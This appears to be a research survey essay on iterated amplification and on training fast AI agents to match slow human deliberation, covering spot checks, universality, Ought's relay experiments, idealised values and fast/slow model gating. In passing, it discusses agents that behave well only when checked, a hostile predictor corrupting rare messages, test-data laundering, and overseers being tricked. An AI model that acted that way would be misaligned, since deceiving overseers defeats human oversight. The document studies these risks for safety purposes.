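The test emails need to be new. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji passed knowledge of test questions to a tiny two-layer network through training steps that looked legitimate. The network scored up to 75% on a difficult science test without any real ability to reason. An agent that had absorbed old emails this way would agree with the tree on all of them but might fail on a new one.

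Spot checks on real decisions avoid this problem. Developers pick some of the agent's emails at random, have a person think about each for a week, and compare the person's answers with the agent's. The person shouldn't see the agent's reply first, because people who had Gemini's help tended to adopt its mistakes. Picking emails at random after the agent has replied also makes it harder for an agent with its own aims to behave well only when someone is checking.

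If 300 random checks find no disagreement, developers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million checks, which at a week of deliberation each would take about 60,000 working years. Spot checks can therefore measure ordinary approximation error but can't rule out a rare disaster.

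Yudkowsky arrived at a similar figure for a scheme in which many predictors compete and developers discard the unfaithful ones. To corrupt one message in a million, a hostile predictor has to lower the probability it gives to what a real person would write by only 0.0001%, so each comparison with a real person counts very slightly against it. Yudkowsky estimated that exposing such predictors might take 14 million comparisons, each requiring a day of human thought. Christiano expected that, under plausible assumptions, better mathematics could reduce this to a fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor.

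Active learning, for instance on emails where several candidate agents disagree, makes each check more informative but misses the mistakes that those agents share.

Other tests compare the agent's answers with each other, so they need little or no slow thought and can cover millions of emails. The agent's choice shouldn't change when the client writes "nine in the morning" instead of "9 a.m.". If it prefers Thursday to Friday and Friday to Monday, it should prefer Thursday to Monday.

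The most informative comparison comes from Christiano's equation J = R(J). A person spends a day on an email, consulting the agent as often as they like, and developers check whether the agent would have immediately given the answer the person reached. If the answers often differ, the agent's can't be the person's considered judgment. Agreement is weaker evidence, since Christiano's virus answer would pass the test every time.

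## Is the slow process a good standard?

A perfectly faithful agent would repeat every mistake its reference process makes. On Arbital, Christiano gives the example of a four-year-old who has a few days to answer a question about political economy, and who can ask an oracle for the child's own considered judgment on any other question. Christiano expects an answer no better than the child's first reaction. Adding more copies of the child to the deliberation wouldn't help, because every copy would also be four years old.

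Adults can see what is wrong with the child's answer because they know more. Someone much cleverer might see an adult's considered judgment the same way, and conclude that the process was fine but the adult wasn't smart enough to carry it out.

### Universality

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that adults have passed a threshold of *universality* that four-year-olds haven't. Roughly, a universal thinker can work through any kind of question that anyone can, given enough time and help. His evidence is that adults know to ask "How should I approach this question?", and that a few days are long enough to act on the answer. He expects that adults would also do badly if they had only a few seconds per question.

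The threshold is clearest in chess, where anyone who can reliably list the legal moves and combine the oracle's answers would play perfectly, and a four-year-old who can't would play terribly. Political economy has no such simple rule, so it is harder to say where the threshold is, or whether there is one.

A simple model shows how a modest difference between two thinkers could become a huge one. Suppose each round of reflection corrects a fraction *f* of the thinker's wrong answers and spoils a fraction *s* of the right ones. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong before a round, the share afterwards is

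*e*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

With more rounds, the error rate settles at *s*/(*s* + *f*), wherever it started, where *f* is the share of errors corrected in each round and *s* is the share of right answers spoiled. An adult who corrects 30% of errors and spoils 1% of right answers ends up wrong about 3% of the time. A child who corrects 5% and spoils 20% ends up wrong 80% of the time, even after starting with a book of correct answers. Christiano mentions error correction as one possible source of universality. But nobody can measure *f* and *s* on the questions that matter most, because that requires already knowing the right answers.

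Even if there is no threshold, Christiano thinks people's considered judgment is probably much wiser than they are. That would be good enough for handling a client's email, but it is less reassuring for decisions that no human can check.

Christiano later attempted a stricter definition in *Towards formalizing universality*. The concern there is whether an overseer can keep up with the model in training, since a model that understood something its overseer didn't could use it to trick the overseer. No fixed overseer can outdo every possible computation, so the definition gives the overseer slightly more resources than the computation it has to match. Let 𝔼¹ stand for the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² for any beliefs that one could reasonably attribute to the computation, and 𝔼 for the expectations of an outside observer. The overseer *dominates* the computation if, for every bounded quantity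 *X* and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[*X* | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ]

For example, the overseer might estimate a 70% chance that the client renews the contract, while a prediction program gives 40%. An observer who learns both figures should still say 70%, because the overseer has already taken into account any useful information in the program's prediction.

This is a demanding requirement. Developers may have found the program by trying millions of candidates and keeping the one that best predicted past renewals. Its record is a good reason to trust it even if nobody understands how it works, so the overseer can't ignore it. Christiano suggests that HCH could examine the program's rules, check how well they fit the past data, and follow the program's deductions step by step. He presents the definition as preliminary and thinks practical versions of HCH would need further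 ideas to meet it.

### Many short thinkers or one long one

A buyer comparing neighbourhoods in 200 cities can hand most of the work to copies, because the checks are independent. Supporters of HCH have used this example to suggest that a large tree is like one person thinking for a very long time. A critic replied that the two are not structurally equivalent, and that long thought is only one of many ways to be capable. The supporters largely agreed. They need a team of non-experts to match an expert. One of them imagined 2^100 copies of a business owner, none with legal training, drafting a contract as good as one written by an owner who is also an expert in contracts.

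Critics think ordinary business is evidence against dividing a deliberation among a tree of copies. They expect an owner and a lawyer to produce a worse contract together than one person with both kinds of knowledge, because the owner doesn't know which facts matter legally and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. In engineering, the best fix for a faulty laser may be a change to the software, which only somebody who understands both will notice. On the other hand, production lines and competitive markets divide enormous jobs among people who know little about the whole. The copies would also have fewer conflicts of interest than people in a company, though they could still misunderstand each other.

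The time each worker has makes a large difference. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano asked a doubter whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could really fail to match one scientist working for a year. The doubter conceded that they could probably match it, but didn't think 10 million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, because each would need time to catch up, which the doubter guessed might take a day or two.

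If catching up takes two days, each week-long scientist has five days left, and the 100,000 of them together do nearly 1,400 years of useful work. Scientists with ten minutes each never catch up, so adding more of them achieves nothing unless they act as "human transistors", following small instructions without knowing their purpose. Christiano answered that knowledge can be divided as well as work. One person could be responsible for the first half of a theory and another for the second half, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both". This would avoid the need to catch up, if ideas can be divided that neatly.

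### Inventing something nobody in the tree understands

Yudkowsky turned this worry into a test case. In it, clever workers who know only arithmetic must together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Each worker lives for one day, long enough to learn some algebra.

He chose it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough to use. In training, the *gradient* shows how the network's error changes as each parameter changes. The *Hessian* shows how the gradient itself changes, and contains one number for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The method never writes this table out. It needs only the effect of the Hessian H in a chosen direction *v*, which it can estimate from two gradients:

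H*v* ≈ [*g*(θ + ε*v*) − *g*(θ)] / ε

Here θ is the current parameters, *g* is the gradient and ε is a very small number. Anyone who knows calculus can follow this. Yudkowsky doesn't see how people new to algebra would come up with it, or recognise it if one of them did.

Yudkowsky accepts that the workers could succeed by carrying out the steps of an intelligent program that none of them understands, but then their good intentions would no longer protect anybody. He compares this with John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room can answer questions in Chinese, but the person inside doesn't understand Chinese, so they can't express their own taste when the room orders a meal. Similarly, decent workers who don't understand the optimisation method can't tell whether the system is using it for good or evil.

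Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argued that systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures, so designers should build capable systems without those pressures. He also agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. If a problem needs a sudden insight, the tree could generate many ideas and pick out the good ones, provided it can evaluate them without selecting bad ideas that sound persuasive. Christiano thought the rest of the disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be divided, and he hoped to settle it with experiments.

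In 2018 Christiano ruled out testing Yudkowsky's exact example because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT shows that this is no longer true. A fair test would still need workers who don't know calculus at the start, and current language models have learned it from their training data.

Ought described the same difficulty in a 2018 presentation. The tree can run any algorithm, so it can fail only if short tasks can't be combined to find the right one. Ought considered problems from halfway through a mathematics textbook especially hard. A reader who gets that far has built up concepts by solving many easier problems, but a team whose members have 15 minutes each would have to replace that experience with explicit notes. Ought wasn't sure how to do this.

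### Trying it with people

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteers worked with Ought on programming puzzles in relay (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). Each player had ten minutes with a puzzle, then passed their notes and code to someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four.

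The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so many puzzles got about as much time as a single person would have needed. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work. It failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code, which nobody found in their ten minutes.

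Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players had little practice and that the experiment didn't include a rigorous comparison with people working alone. A relay also differs from HCH because players inherit everything their predecessors wrote instead of receiving one small question. Still, the results fit the doubter's point about catching up, at least when workers have ten minutes.

By October 2019, Ought had switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work, and more than 60 participants were contributing over 150 hours a week in total (Ought, 2019). The new experiments test a weaker claim, since people may be able to check an answer in pieces even if they couldn't have produced it that way.

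In the main published experiment, Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert then supported the claim, true or false, with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

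| What judges could see | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw some evidence did better than those who saw none, which is encouraging. But the researchers chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results, and with other reasonable settings the accuracy in the last row fell to 59% or 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the data don't show whether longer arguments were better than short ones.

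The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one case, an expert supported the false claim that a film featured high-school activists with quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that the reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom was a college graduate, but the second expert couldn't fit that evidence into a short quotation. In another review, a whole paragraph of description made a film sound good although no single sentence did. OpenAI's book summaries had similar trouble conveying resentment that builds up over many chapters. The assistant might also miss the client's impatience if it shows only in the tone of a year's emails.

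Ought hoped that larger trees and better instructions would help, and these small experiments can't rule that out. The experiments do show that a person's judgment of the whole can differ from a combination of judgments of its parts, even when everyone is trying to be helpful. Designers who want the conclusion the assistant itself would reach after a week of thought can't assume that a tree of agents that each think only briefly would reach the same one.

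### What people would want on reflection

Even a very capable process needs some standard for questions about what to value, where there may be no independent fact to get right. Philosophers have suggested several ways to derive one from idealised thought. John Rawls described *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit. The assistant may believe that the client's convenience comes first, and also that it is wrong to wake an engineer at two in the morning. It has to revise one of these beliefs, and might settle on "the client's convenience comes first, within reasonable hours". Christiano borrowed the term for his equation J = R(J), which requires only that further thought change nothing.

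In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed an *ideal observer*, who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. On this view, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. Peter Railton's *ideal adviser*, from 1986, is a fully informed version of a particular person. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie is dehydrated and longs for milk, which would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for him. Hugh, who rates an agent's actions after hours of thought, is a modest version of an ideal adviser.

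Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) applies the idea to all of humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes only where they agree.

### When idealised selves disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is attracted to views that treat idealised deliberation as the standard for a person's values, but sets out several problems with them in *On the limits of idealized values*. The easy cases are those where deliberation corrects a mistake of fact. For example, someone who wants their puppy to be happy would stop caring about its happiness if they learned that it was an unconscious robot. But most reflection on values also has to settle conflicts between things the person already cares about, and more facts may not settle those.

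The order of reflection can matter too. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it will afterwards regard the change as an insight, while one who hasn't read it will regard the change as brainwashing. If the same altruist had first spent a year nursing a sick friend, the novel might have had no effect. The two versions of this altruist could end up with the same information but different values. Two equally careful runs of the slow process could therefore reach different answers, and a fast agent could match only one of them.

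Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed adviser may not be possible. To know what a life is like, a person needs the traits and outlook of someone who lives it, and nobody can have the traits for every possible life at once. Living the lives one after another doesn't solve the problem, since each life changes how the next one seems.

A designer could try to specify the correct way to reflect, but Carlsmith doubts that anyone can justify the choice. Choosing the methods that a person favours now fails if they are torn between several, and it assumes that they can't be mistaken about method. Choosing the methods they would favour after reflection is circular. Someone brainwashed by a machine into wanting only paperclips might also approve of the machine. There is also no obvious point at which to stop reflecting. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would give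 a good standard, a hundred copies thinking for a million years might give a better one. HCH has the same problem, because somebody has to choose how long each copy gets to think.

Carlsmith considers two hopeful replies. The first is that many different procedures might reach the same conclusions, although nobody knows whether they would. The second is that procedures that disagree might still rule out many of the same options. Hardly any version of a person, for example, would decide to devote their life to eating bricks. This limited agreement may be enough for an assistant writing an email to a client, since no plausible week of reflection would lead it to insult the client, even if the results differed widely on the meaning of a good life.

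Even if every procedure agrees, it's still an open question whether a person should defer to the result. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why to the original Carlsmith. It doesn't follow that the original has to obey this being, even if he might have become it by steps that each seemed sensible. Rosati likewise questions why a person should defer to an adviser who may have changed beyond recognition by learning so much. Carlsmith would treat idealised selves as advisers whose views a person can accept or reject. A commenter on the essay suggested idealising in small steps, with each version approving the next, and thought this would be most useful at the start, when the obvious problems are things like the risk of extinction.

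Small steps also suit a fast agent, because people can compare its answers with those of a slightly more reflective version of themselves. But if Carlsmith is right, choosing how far to idealise is a value judgment that people can't leave to training.

### Alignment in unfamiliar circumstances

Stuart Armstrong's related objection to ALBA is that "aligned" may have no fixed meaning as an agent becomes more capable. A powerful agent can create circumstances in which nobody has tested its reward, even though its goal hasn't changed. One could say that things went wrong when the powerful agent took over, when an earlier agent learned the reward, or at the very beginning, when humans lacked the imagination to test the reward properly.

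Christiano answered that an agent is aligned if it is doing its best to do what its user wants, so an agent that handed its successor a reward that clearly conflicted with human interests would already have failed that test. Armstrong replied that the hard part is establishing what people want in exotic circumstances, especially since people are easy to manipulate. Christiano didn't think an agent needed to know this, since he doesn't fully know what Armstrong wants even in everyday life but can still try to help him, and could do the same for an alien with a completely different mind.

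This answer deals well with the agent's motives, but it is less help to designers who want the agent to reach the conclusion a long deliberation would have reached, since an agent can mean well and still guess wrong. Christiano acknowledged a version of this problem when he said that a trained model may generalise disastrously to situations it hasn't seen. Armstrong thought this probably summed up his own whole objection.

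Wei Dai worries that people may converge on false philosophical conclusions during the deliberation, including conclusions about their own values, because an AI has led them there or has let through persuasive messages from other AIs. Dai doesn't think such an AI could count as benign, and doubts that anyone could show an AI to be free of this fault until someone understands what makes philosophical reasoning correct.

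Christiano uses "benign" more narrowly, for an AI that isn't actively working towards something bad. A window is benign, he said, although it won't protect anyone from a sight that drives them mad. He accepted that people might deliberate badly, but pointed out that they could also do so without AI. He wants AI not to force people to settle such questions earlier than they otherwise would.

A commenter on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* saw only two ways to be confident in an artificial deliberation. One is to understand what makes reasoning good and check that the AI reasons that way, which the commenter thought impossible for a machine-learned imitation of a person. The other is to show that the AI reaches nearly the same conclusions as a group of people in ideal conditions, a test the commenter expected any particular design to fail.

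Christiano replied that an aligned AI has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, but it doesn't have to share the preferences they would have afterwards. He compared such an AI to a toaster made by an ordinary engineer, which he would use without a philosophical theory of how engineers think. The commenter objected that a toaster doesn't influence anyone's reasoning, whereas the imitation would be doing the reasoning.

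The objection is strong against an agent meant to replace deliberation on deep questions, but it matters much less for one that answers the client's email and leaves those questions open. Christiano's reply therefore supports a narrower goal than his original definition did, since that definition let considered judgment cover any question.

### Whose deliberation?

Somebody has to choose Hugh, and *Towards formalizing universality* shows that the choice affects competence as well as values, because whether an overseer counts as universal depends on the beliefs of the person assessing it. Christiano could regard a debate as universal if he judged it himself, but he could regard one judged by Alice as universal only if he believed that she knew everything he knows. Similarly, Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well, but users with different beliefs might disagree.

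Choosing one trustworthy person doesn't remove the problem. Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano reasonably aligned, but a commenter on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* thought that most people who gained enormous power would accidentally destroy themselves. The commenter hoped to avoid this now, but didn't think they would have been safe five years earlier, even by their own values. The standard therefore depends on both whose judgments developers record and when they record them.

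A group also has the problem of combining its members' conclusions. Suppose the assistant, the client and the engineer each spend a week thinking about the review and then rank three options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Thursday at four | Friday at four | Written summary |
| Client | Friday at four | Written summary | Thursday at four |
| Engineer | Written summary | Thursday at four | Friday at four |

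Two of the three prefer Thursday to Friday, two prefer Friday to a summary, and two prefer a summary to Thursday. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the option they leave until last always wins. More thought won't help if each of them has already reached a considered judgment. They also can't vote on the best voting rule without first choosing a rule for that vote.

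Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is meant to hold back where wishes conflict like this, but the client still needs a reply, and not replying is also a decision. Extrapolated volition is also based only on human wishes, so animals count only as far as people care about them. In an office, the employer usually decides whose judgment the assistant should follow. An agent trained on that person's judgments can match them exactly and still give the engineer good reason to object.

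## When is the fast agent worth using, and when should it slow down?

If a client wants an answer before the office closes, a decent answer that day is more useful than a perfect one next week. For larger decisions, the time pressure often comes from other people who won't wait.

### Losing while you think

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano (2021) imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the future and would like years to think it over. If Alice stops to think while Bob keeps building wealth, she may have little influence left by the time she reaches a conclusion. Competition also distorts people's thinking by pushing them to delegate to whichever AI is available first and to adopt whatever ideas spread best.

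Alice and Bob could agree to pause, but they would have to stop any economic activity that might later give one of them an advantage. Christiano prefers to separate deliberation from economic activity. Each of them would have an AI to earn money and keep them safe while they deliberate at their own pace, and they would decide later how to use what the AI had gained. Alice's AI would have to keep her options open, but it wouldn't have to predict her conclusions.

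Bargaining is harder to put off. While neither party knows who will end up stronger, both have a reason to promise fair treatment, but that reason disappears once one is clearly ahead. Christiano suggests a quick, minimal agreement, such as a promise to divide resources much later according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned who won. His tentative best guess was that people would quickly reach agreements to protect slow deliberators, and that some would then deliberate for years or decades.

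### What can wait

Waiting may lose very little if everyone does it. Christiano guessed that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the future's value. He also guessed that about 10% of that value would be lost to mistakes in deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder mistakes. On these figures, ten years of delay would lose a hundred-millionth of the total. If the extra thought prevented even a thousandth of the avoidable loss, it would save 10,000 times as much as the delay lost. But someone who waits alone while others claim the resources could lose nearly everything.

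Christiano thought the avoidable loss would come mainly from people locking in a poor view, so he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. Wei Dai expected bad deliberation to waste more than half of the future's value, and doubted that people deliberate well without competition. In Dai's account, good habits of reasoning spread partly through conquest and through people copying more successful societies. Without competition, those habits might drift as clothing fashions do. Christiano agreed that competition provides a useful check, but saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck. If Dai is right, slow deliberators will need some outside test of their conclusions as well as extra time.

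A fast agent is most useful for decisions that must be made soon and are easy to undo. At ten to five, the assistant's model can accept a meeting, because the assistant can move it in the morning. But it shouldn't sign a five-year contract then, even if the client is in a hurry. It can often ask for another day, which leaves it free to sign or decline.

### Cheap to run, but perhaps not to build

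Once trained, the agent is an ordinary network, so its speed depends on its size and how much it writes, not on how long its training labels took to produce. In a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Christiano wrote that aligned AIs trained by his method would look basically the same as the unaligned ones people would have trained anyway. He also wanted amplification to happen alongside ordinary training, so that it would take no extra time.

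Arbital's *AI control on cheap* extends the argument to any method of alignment that works but is inefficient. If a safe system needs ten times as much computation as an unsafe one, developers could still use it to oversee the training of an efficient agent. Checking 1% of the agent's training decisions, the share in Christiano's first consultation scheme, would add 10% to the computation used for training decisions and nothing to the computation needed to run the finished agent. *AI control on cheap* concedes that oversight makes training data more expensive, and that this data could be a significant part of the total cost, but expects that developers can make the added expense very small.

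Building the agent could also take too long. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* identifies "date-competitiveness" as a particular concern. A safe system might eventually cost about the same as an unsafe one, but only after a dangerous period in which people know how to build only the unsafe kind.

In a discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the forum commenter Ofer gave a numerical estimate of how much longer OpenAI would need to build an aligned, generally capable agent by iterated amplification than to build any generally capable agent as fast as it could.

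| Time allowed, compared with the unrestricted agent | 1× | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.5× | 2× | 5× | 10× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that this is long enough | 0.1% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If the unrestricted agent took five years, Ofer would give the aligned one a 5% chance of being ready within ten years and a 40% chance of taking more than 500 years. Ofer reasons that developers who can search every possible network design will probably do much better than those limited to designs they can trust.

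Christiano was far more hopeful. In 2017 he gave a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that his basic strategy could eventually train harmless agents as good as the best reinforcement learners. His estimate has no deadline, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

Ofer's figures also depend on the narrow assumptions that the distillation step uses only supervised learning, plus whatever makes it safe, and that the budget is $10 million a year, which is tiny by current standards. Most of the delay would presumably be research, which later agents wouldn't need to repeat. Ofer nevertheless concluded that the method would probably need government help to succeed. Another commenter added that slow progress wouldn't settle the argument, since nobody could tell whether the task was too hard or the researchers had chosen the wrong approach.

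### When to stop and think

Even a cheap, fast agent should hand some decisions back to the slow process. Deliberation pays for itself when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the fast answer is wrong and longer thought would correct it, *L* is the loss from the mistake, and *c* is the cost of deliberating, including the delay. Suppose a day of someone's thought costs $400. If a badly chosen meeting time costs $50, the agent should never ask for a day's deliberation. If a bad contract costs $200,000, the agent should ask whenever *p* is above 0.2%. People can often estimate *L* from the type of decision, but *p* is much harder to estimate.

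Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, proposed research on varying the amount of computation with the question, to see whether this would make Christiano's method more robust and efficient. Researchers have since built *gates*, programs that decide when a fast model should give way to a slower one. He and Feng (2026), in *When to Think Deeply*, describe one for mathematics problems:

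1. A fast model writes only a final answer, which takes about five tokens.
2. The system records signs of how reliable the answer is, such as the probability the model gave to each token, its lead over the next most likely token, and whether the answer is in a readable form.
3. A small network reads the question, the answer and these signs. It predicts how much slow reasoning would improve the answer and how much it would cost.
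4. The system subtracts the predicted cost, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the predicted improvement. If the result reaches a set threshold, it discards the fast answer and gives the question to a reasoning model. Otherwise it releases the fast answer.

To train the gate, He and Feng ran both models on the same problems and compared their answers with the correct ones. They chose the threshold on 2,000 further problems and tested the system on another 5,000, where it used the slow model on 410 (8.2%). The table compares the gate with simpler ways of choosing the same number of problems.

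| How the system chose problems for slow reasoning | Accuracy | Slow calls that corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No slow reasoning | 47.90% | None made |
| At random | 46.76% | 13.4% |
| Smallest lead over the next most likely token | 47.84% | 11.5% |
| Lowest average probability | 48.22% | 21.2% |
| Learned gate | 48.92% | 27.1% |

The learned gate made the best choices, but the gain was small. It corrected 111 wrong answers, yet the total number of correct answers rose by only 51, so the slow model must also have replaced about 60 right answers with wrong ones. Random choices lowered the total by 57, so the slow model was about 14 percentage points less accurate than the fast one on those 410 problems. In this experiment, longer thought was a poor standard for the fast model, and much of the gate's value came from leaving right answers unchanged.

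The slow calls also raised the average number of tokens from 5 to 519. Never using the slow model scored slightly higher on the researchers' combined measure of accuracy and compute (0.479 against 0.473). A stricter threshold sent 2.1% of problems to the slow model, which raised accuracy to 48.20% and used 144 tokens on average.

For an agent that has to match a reference process, developers could instead train the gate on labels that record whether a day's deliberation changed the agent's reply. The gate would then learn to predict when the fast reply and the deliberated reply differ.

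The slow process also needs a stopping rule. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model's internal activity shows roughly how much reasoning it has left to do. They fitted a simple formula for estimating this to 600 mathematics problems and applied it after every step. When little reasoning seemed to remain, they made the model less likely to write words that start another round of reflection. Across six sets of problems, one 7-billion-parameter model used 16% to 39% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

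### A game that doesn't wait

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested gates in the shooting game Doom, where a fast model chooses a command, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, every half second. The first experiment used 600 recorded situations and gave the slow model as long as it needed. A choice counted as correct if it matched a fixed-rule program's choice.

A small fast model called Laya agreed with the program on 56% of decisions, and a much larger reasoning model agreed with it on 69%. When Bailo sent the reasoning model the 30% of decisions Laya was least confident about, the pair reached 75%. Sending it exactly the decisions Laya got wrong would have given 76%.

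Another fast model, Kev, was slightly more accurate than Laya, at 60%, but the same procedure raised its accuracy only to 62%, no better than passing on decisions at random. The procedure worked less well for Kev because its confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Laya was more confident in the right one 89% of the time, and Kev only 61%. An agent that will sometimes ask for help should therefore be chosen partly for how well its low confidence predicts its mistakes, even if another agent is slightly more accurate.

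Laya's advantage over random choice shrank under stricter conditions. It was 15 points in the main test, and 13 points when Bailo used one set of games to choose the fast model and the share of decisions to pass on, then measured the result on other games. When the options were also shuffled, the advantage fell to 8 points, and the pair did no better than the reasoning model alone.

Bailo then let the game run while the slow model thought. The gate called the slow model when the fast model had been unsure for three decisions in a row, or when the player was stuck, couldn't carry out commands, kept repeating one, or had found nowhere new for 15 seconds. The player didn't reach the exit in any of the 33 three-minute games. In most versions that committed to the slow model's plans, the plans were based on information about the game that was typically 9 to 29 seconds old.

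To test how much the slow model's thinking helped, Bailo replaced it with a fixed command to explore whenever the same gate opened. On average, the player covered as much of the map as with the slow model and opened slightly more doors. It died 2.7 times per game, compared with 1.3 with the slow model, but with only three games per condition the difference could be chance. Interrupting a failing routine seems to have helped more than the slow model's thinking did.

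Some of the slow model's reasoning went wrong because it lacked information. Bailo had told it that some doors need keys, but the game's description didn't say which doors were locked. In 17 of 25 cases where an ordinary closed door stopped the player, the slow model decided that the door needed a key.

### The agent that doesn't know it is wrong

Laya's confidence was informative only because it was higher for decisions to fight, which Laya got right 98% of the time, than for decisions to leave, which it always got wrong. Within a single kind of situation, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

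An email agent with this weakness might ask for help with contracts and never with meeting times. It could be as sure about proposing Thursday afternoon to a client in Auckland as to one in London. It would put *p* close to zero, so under the rule for deliberating it would go ahead however large the loss might be. A learned gate can correct some misplaced confidence, but only for the kinds of mistake that appeared in its training.

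Developers therefore need reasons to deliberate that don't depend on the agent's doubts. They can send every contract above a certain value to a person and check a random sample of everything else. They can also use signs of trouble from outside the agent, as Bailo did with failed commands. If a client declines two proposed times in a row, somebody should look at the correspondence, even if the agent is sure of its third suggestion. But these signs appear only after something has gone wrong, so they can't prevent an irreversible first mistake.

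### Deferring to AI on larger decisions

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing AIs nearly all the work of developing more capable AIs, managing the risks from them and choosing a strategy. The argument is again competition, since people who refuse to rely on AI will find it harder to keep up. The handover can happen one task at a time. For example, people could keep making the strategic choices until later AIs are good enough to take over. AIs could also ask people for advice.

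Asking people may soon become too slow. Redwood Research suggests that AIs about as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. Such an AI would lose at least a month of its own working time if it waited a day for an answer. The proposal still leaves long-term choices about values to people, including how to govern the Earth, and asks the AIs to keep options open in the meantime. This is close to what Christiano wanted for Alice and Bob.

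Redwood Research tentatively gives AIs that start out well a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of perhaps one month. That figure leaves out much of the danger, because it assumes a good start and the analysis mostly sets aside the possibility that the AIs are secretly working against people or behave differently in tests. The AIs would also have to make some judgments with little or no feedback, where it would be hardest to notice that an AI was confidently wrong. Redwood also warns that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks, and that more time for safety work would be much better.

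### Sending an agent to deliberate for you

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name that already lets AI agents take part in group deliberations for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At regular intervals, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges its notes sufficient for. It writes an opinion for the user and ranks statements the group might adopt, and a voting rule picks the winner. The user doesn't have to be present or even know the deliberation is happening.

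The agent's judgment that it knows enough is the kind of gate that worked poorly for Kev. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote by themselves began with "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had notes that the researchers counted as substantial, but notes needed only 200 characters, or two or three sentences, to qualify.

Across the site, opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where identical texts score 1) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from interviews and the users interviewed may have held unusually firm views.

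Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting the notes does not change the agent's earlier contributions, so a user whose agent contributes often can have many old opinions to fix. Low and colleagues propose that users who make a correction should say whether the agent got them wrong or they have changed their mind. Developers need this distinction to measure fidelity, because only the first kind of correction shows that the agent misrepresented the user at the time.

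Low and Duys write in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that an agent has to learn to tell whether it has a real basis to speak for someone or is only guessing. They also think people will check their agents only if the outcome matters to them. Interviews can introduce errors too. For example, a parent asked about children's mental health online may lean towards banning social media for under-15s, but the same parent may lean against a ban when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

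Low and Duys also acknowledge that people sharpen their views and build civic habits by arguing things through, and that these skills could decay if agents always take their place. Even perfectly faithful agents would not prevent this. The decay could eventually make the agents worse too, since their training depends on people who are still good at deliberating.
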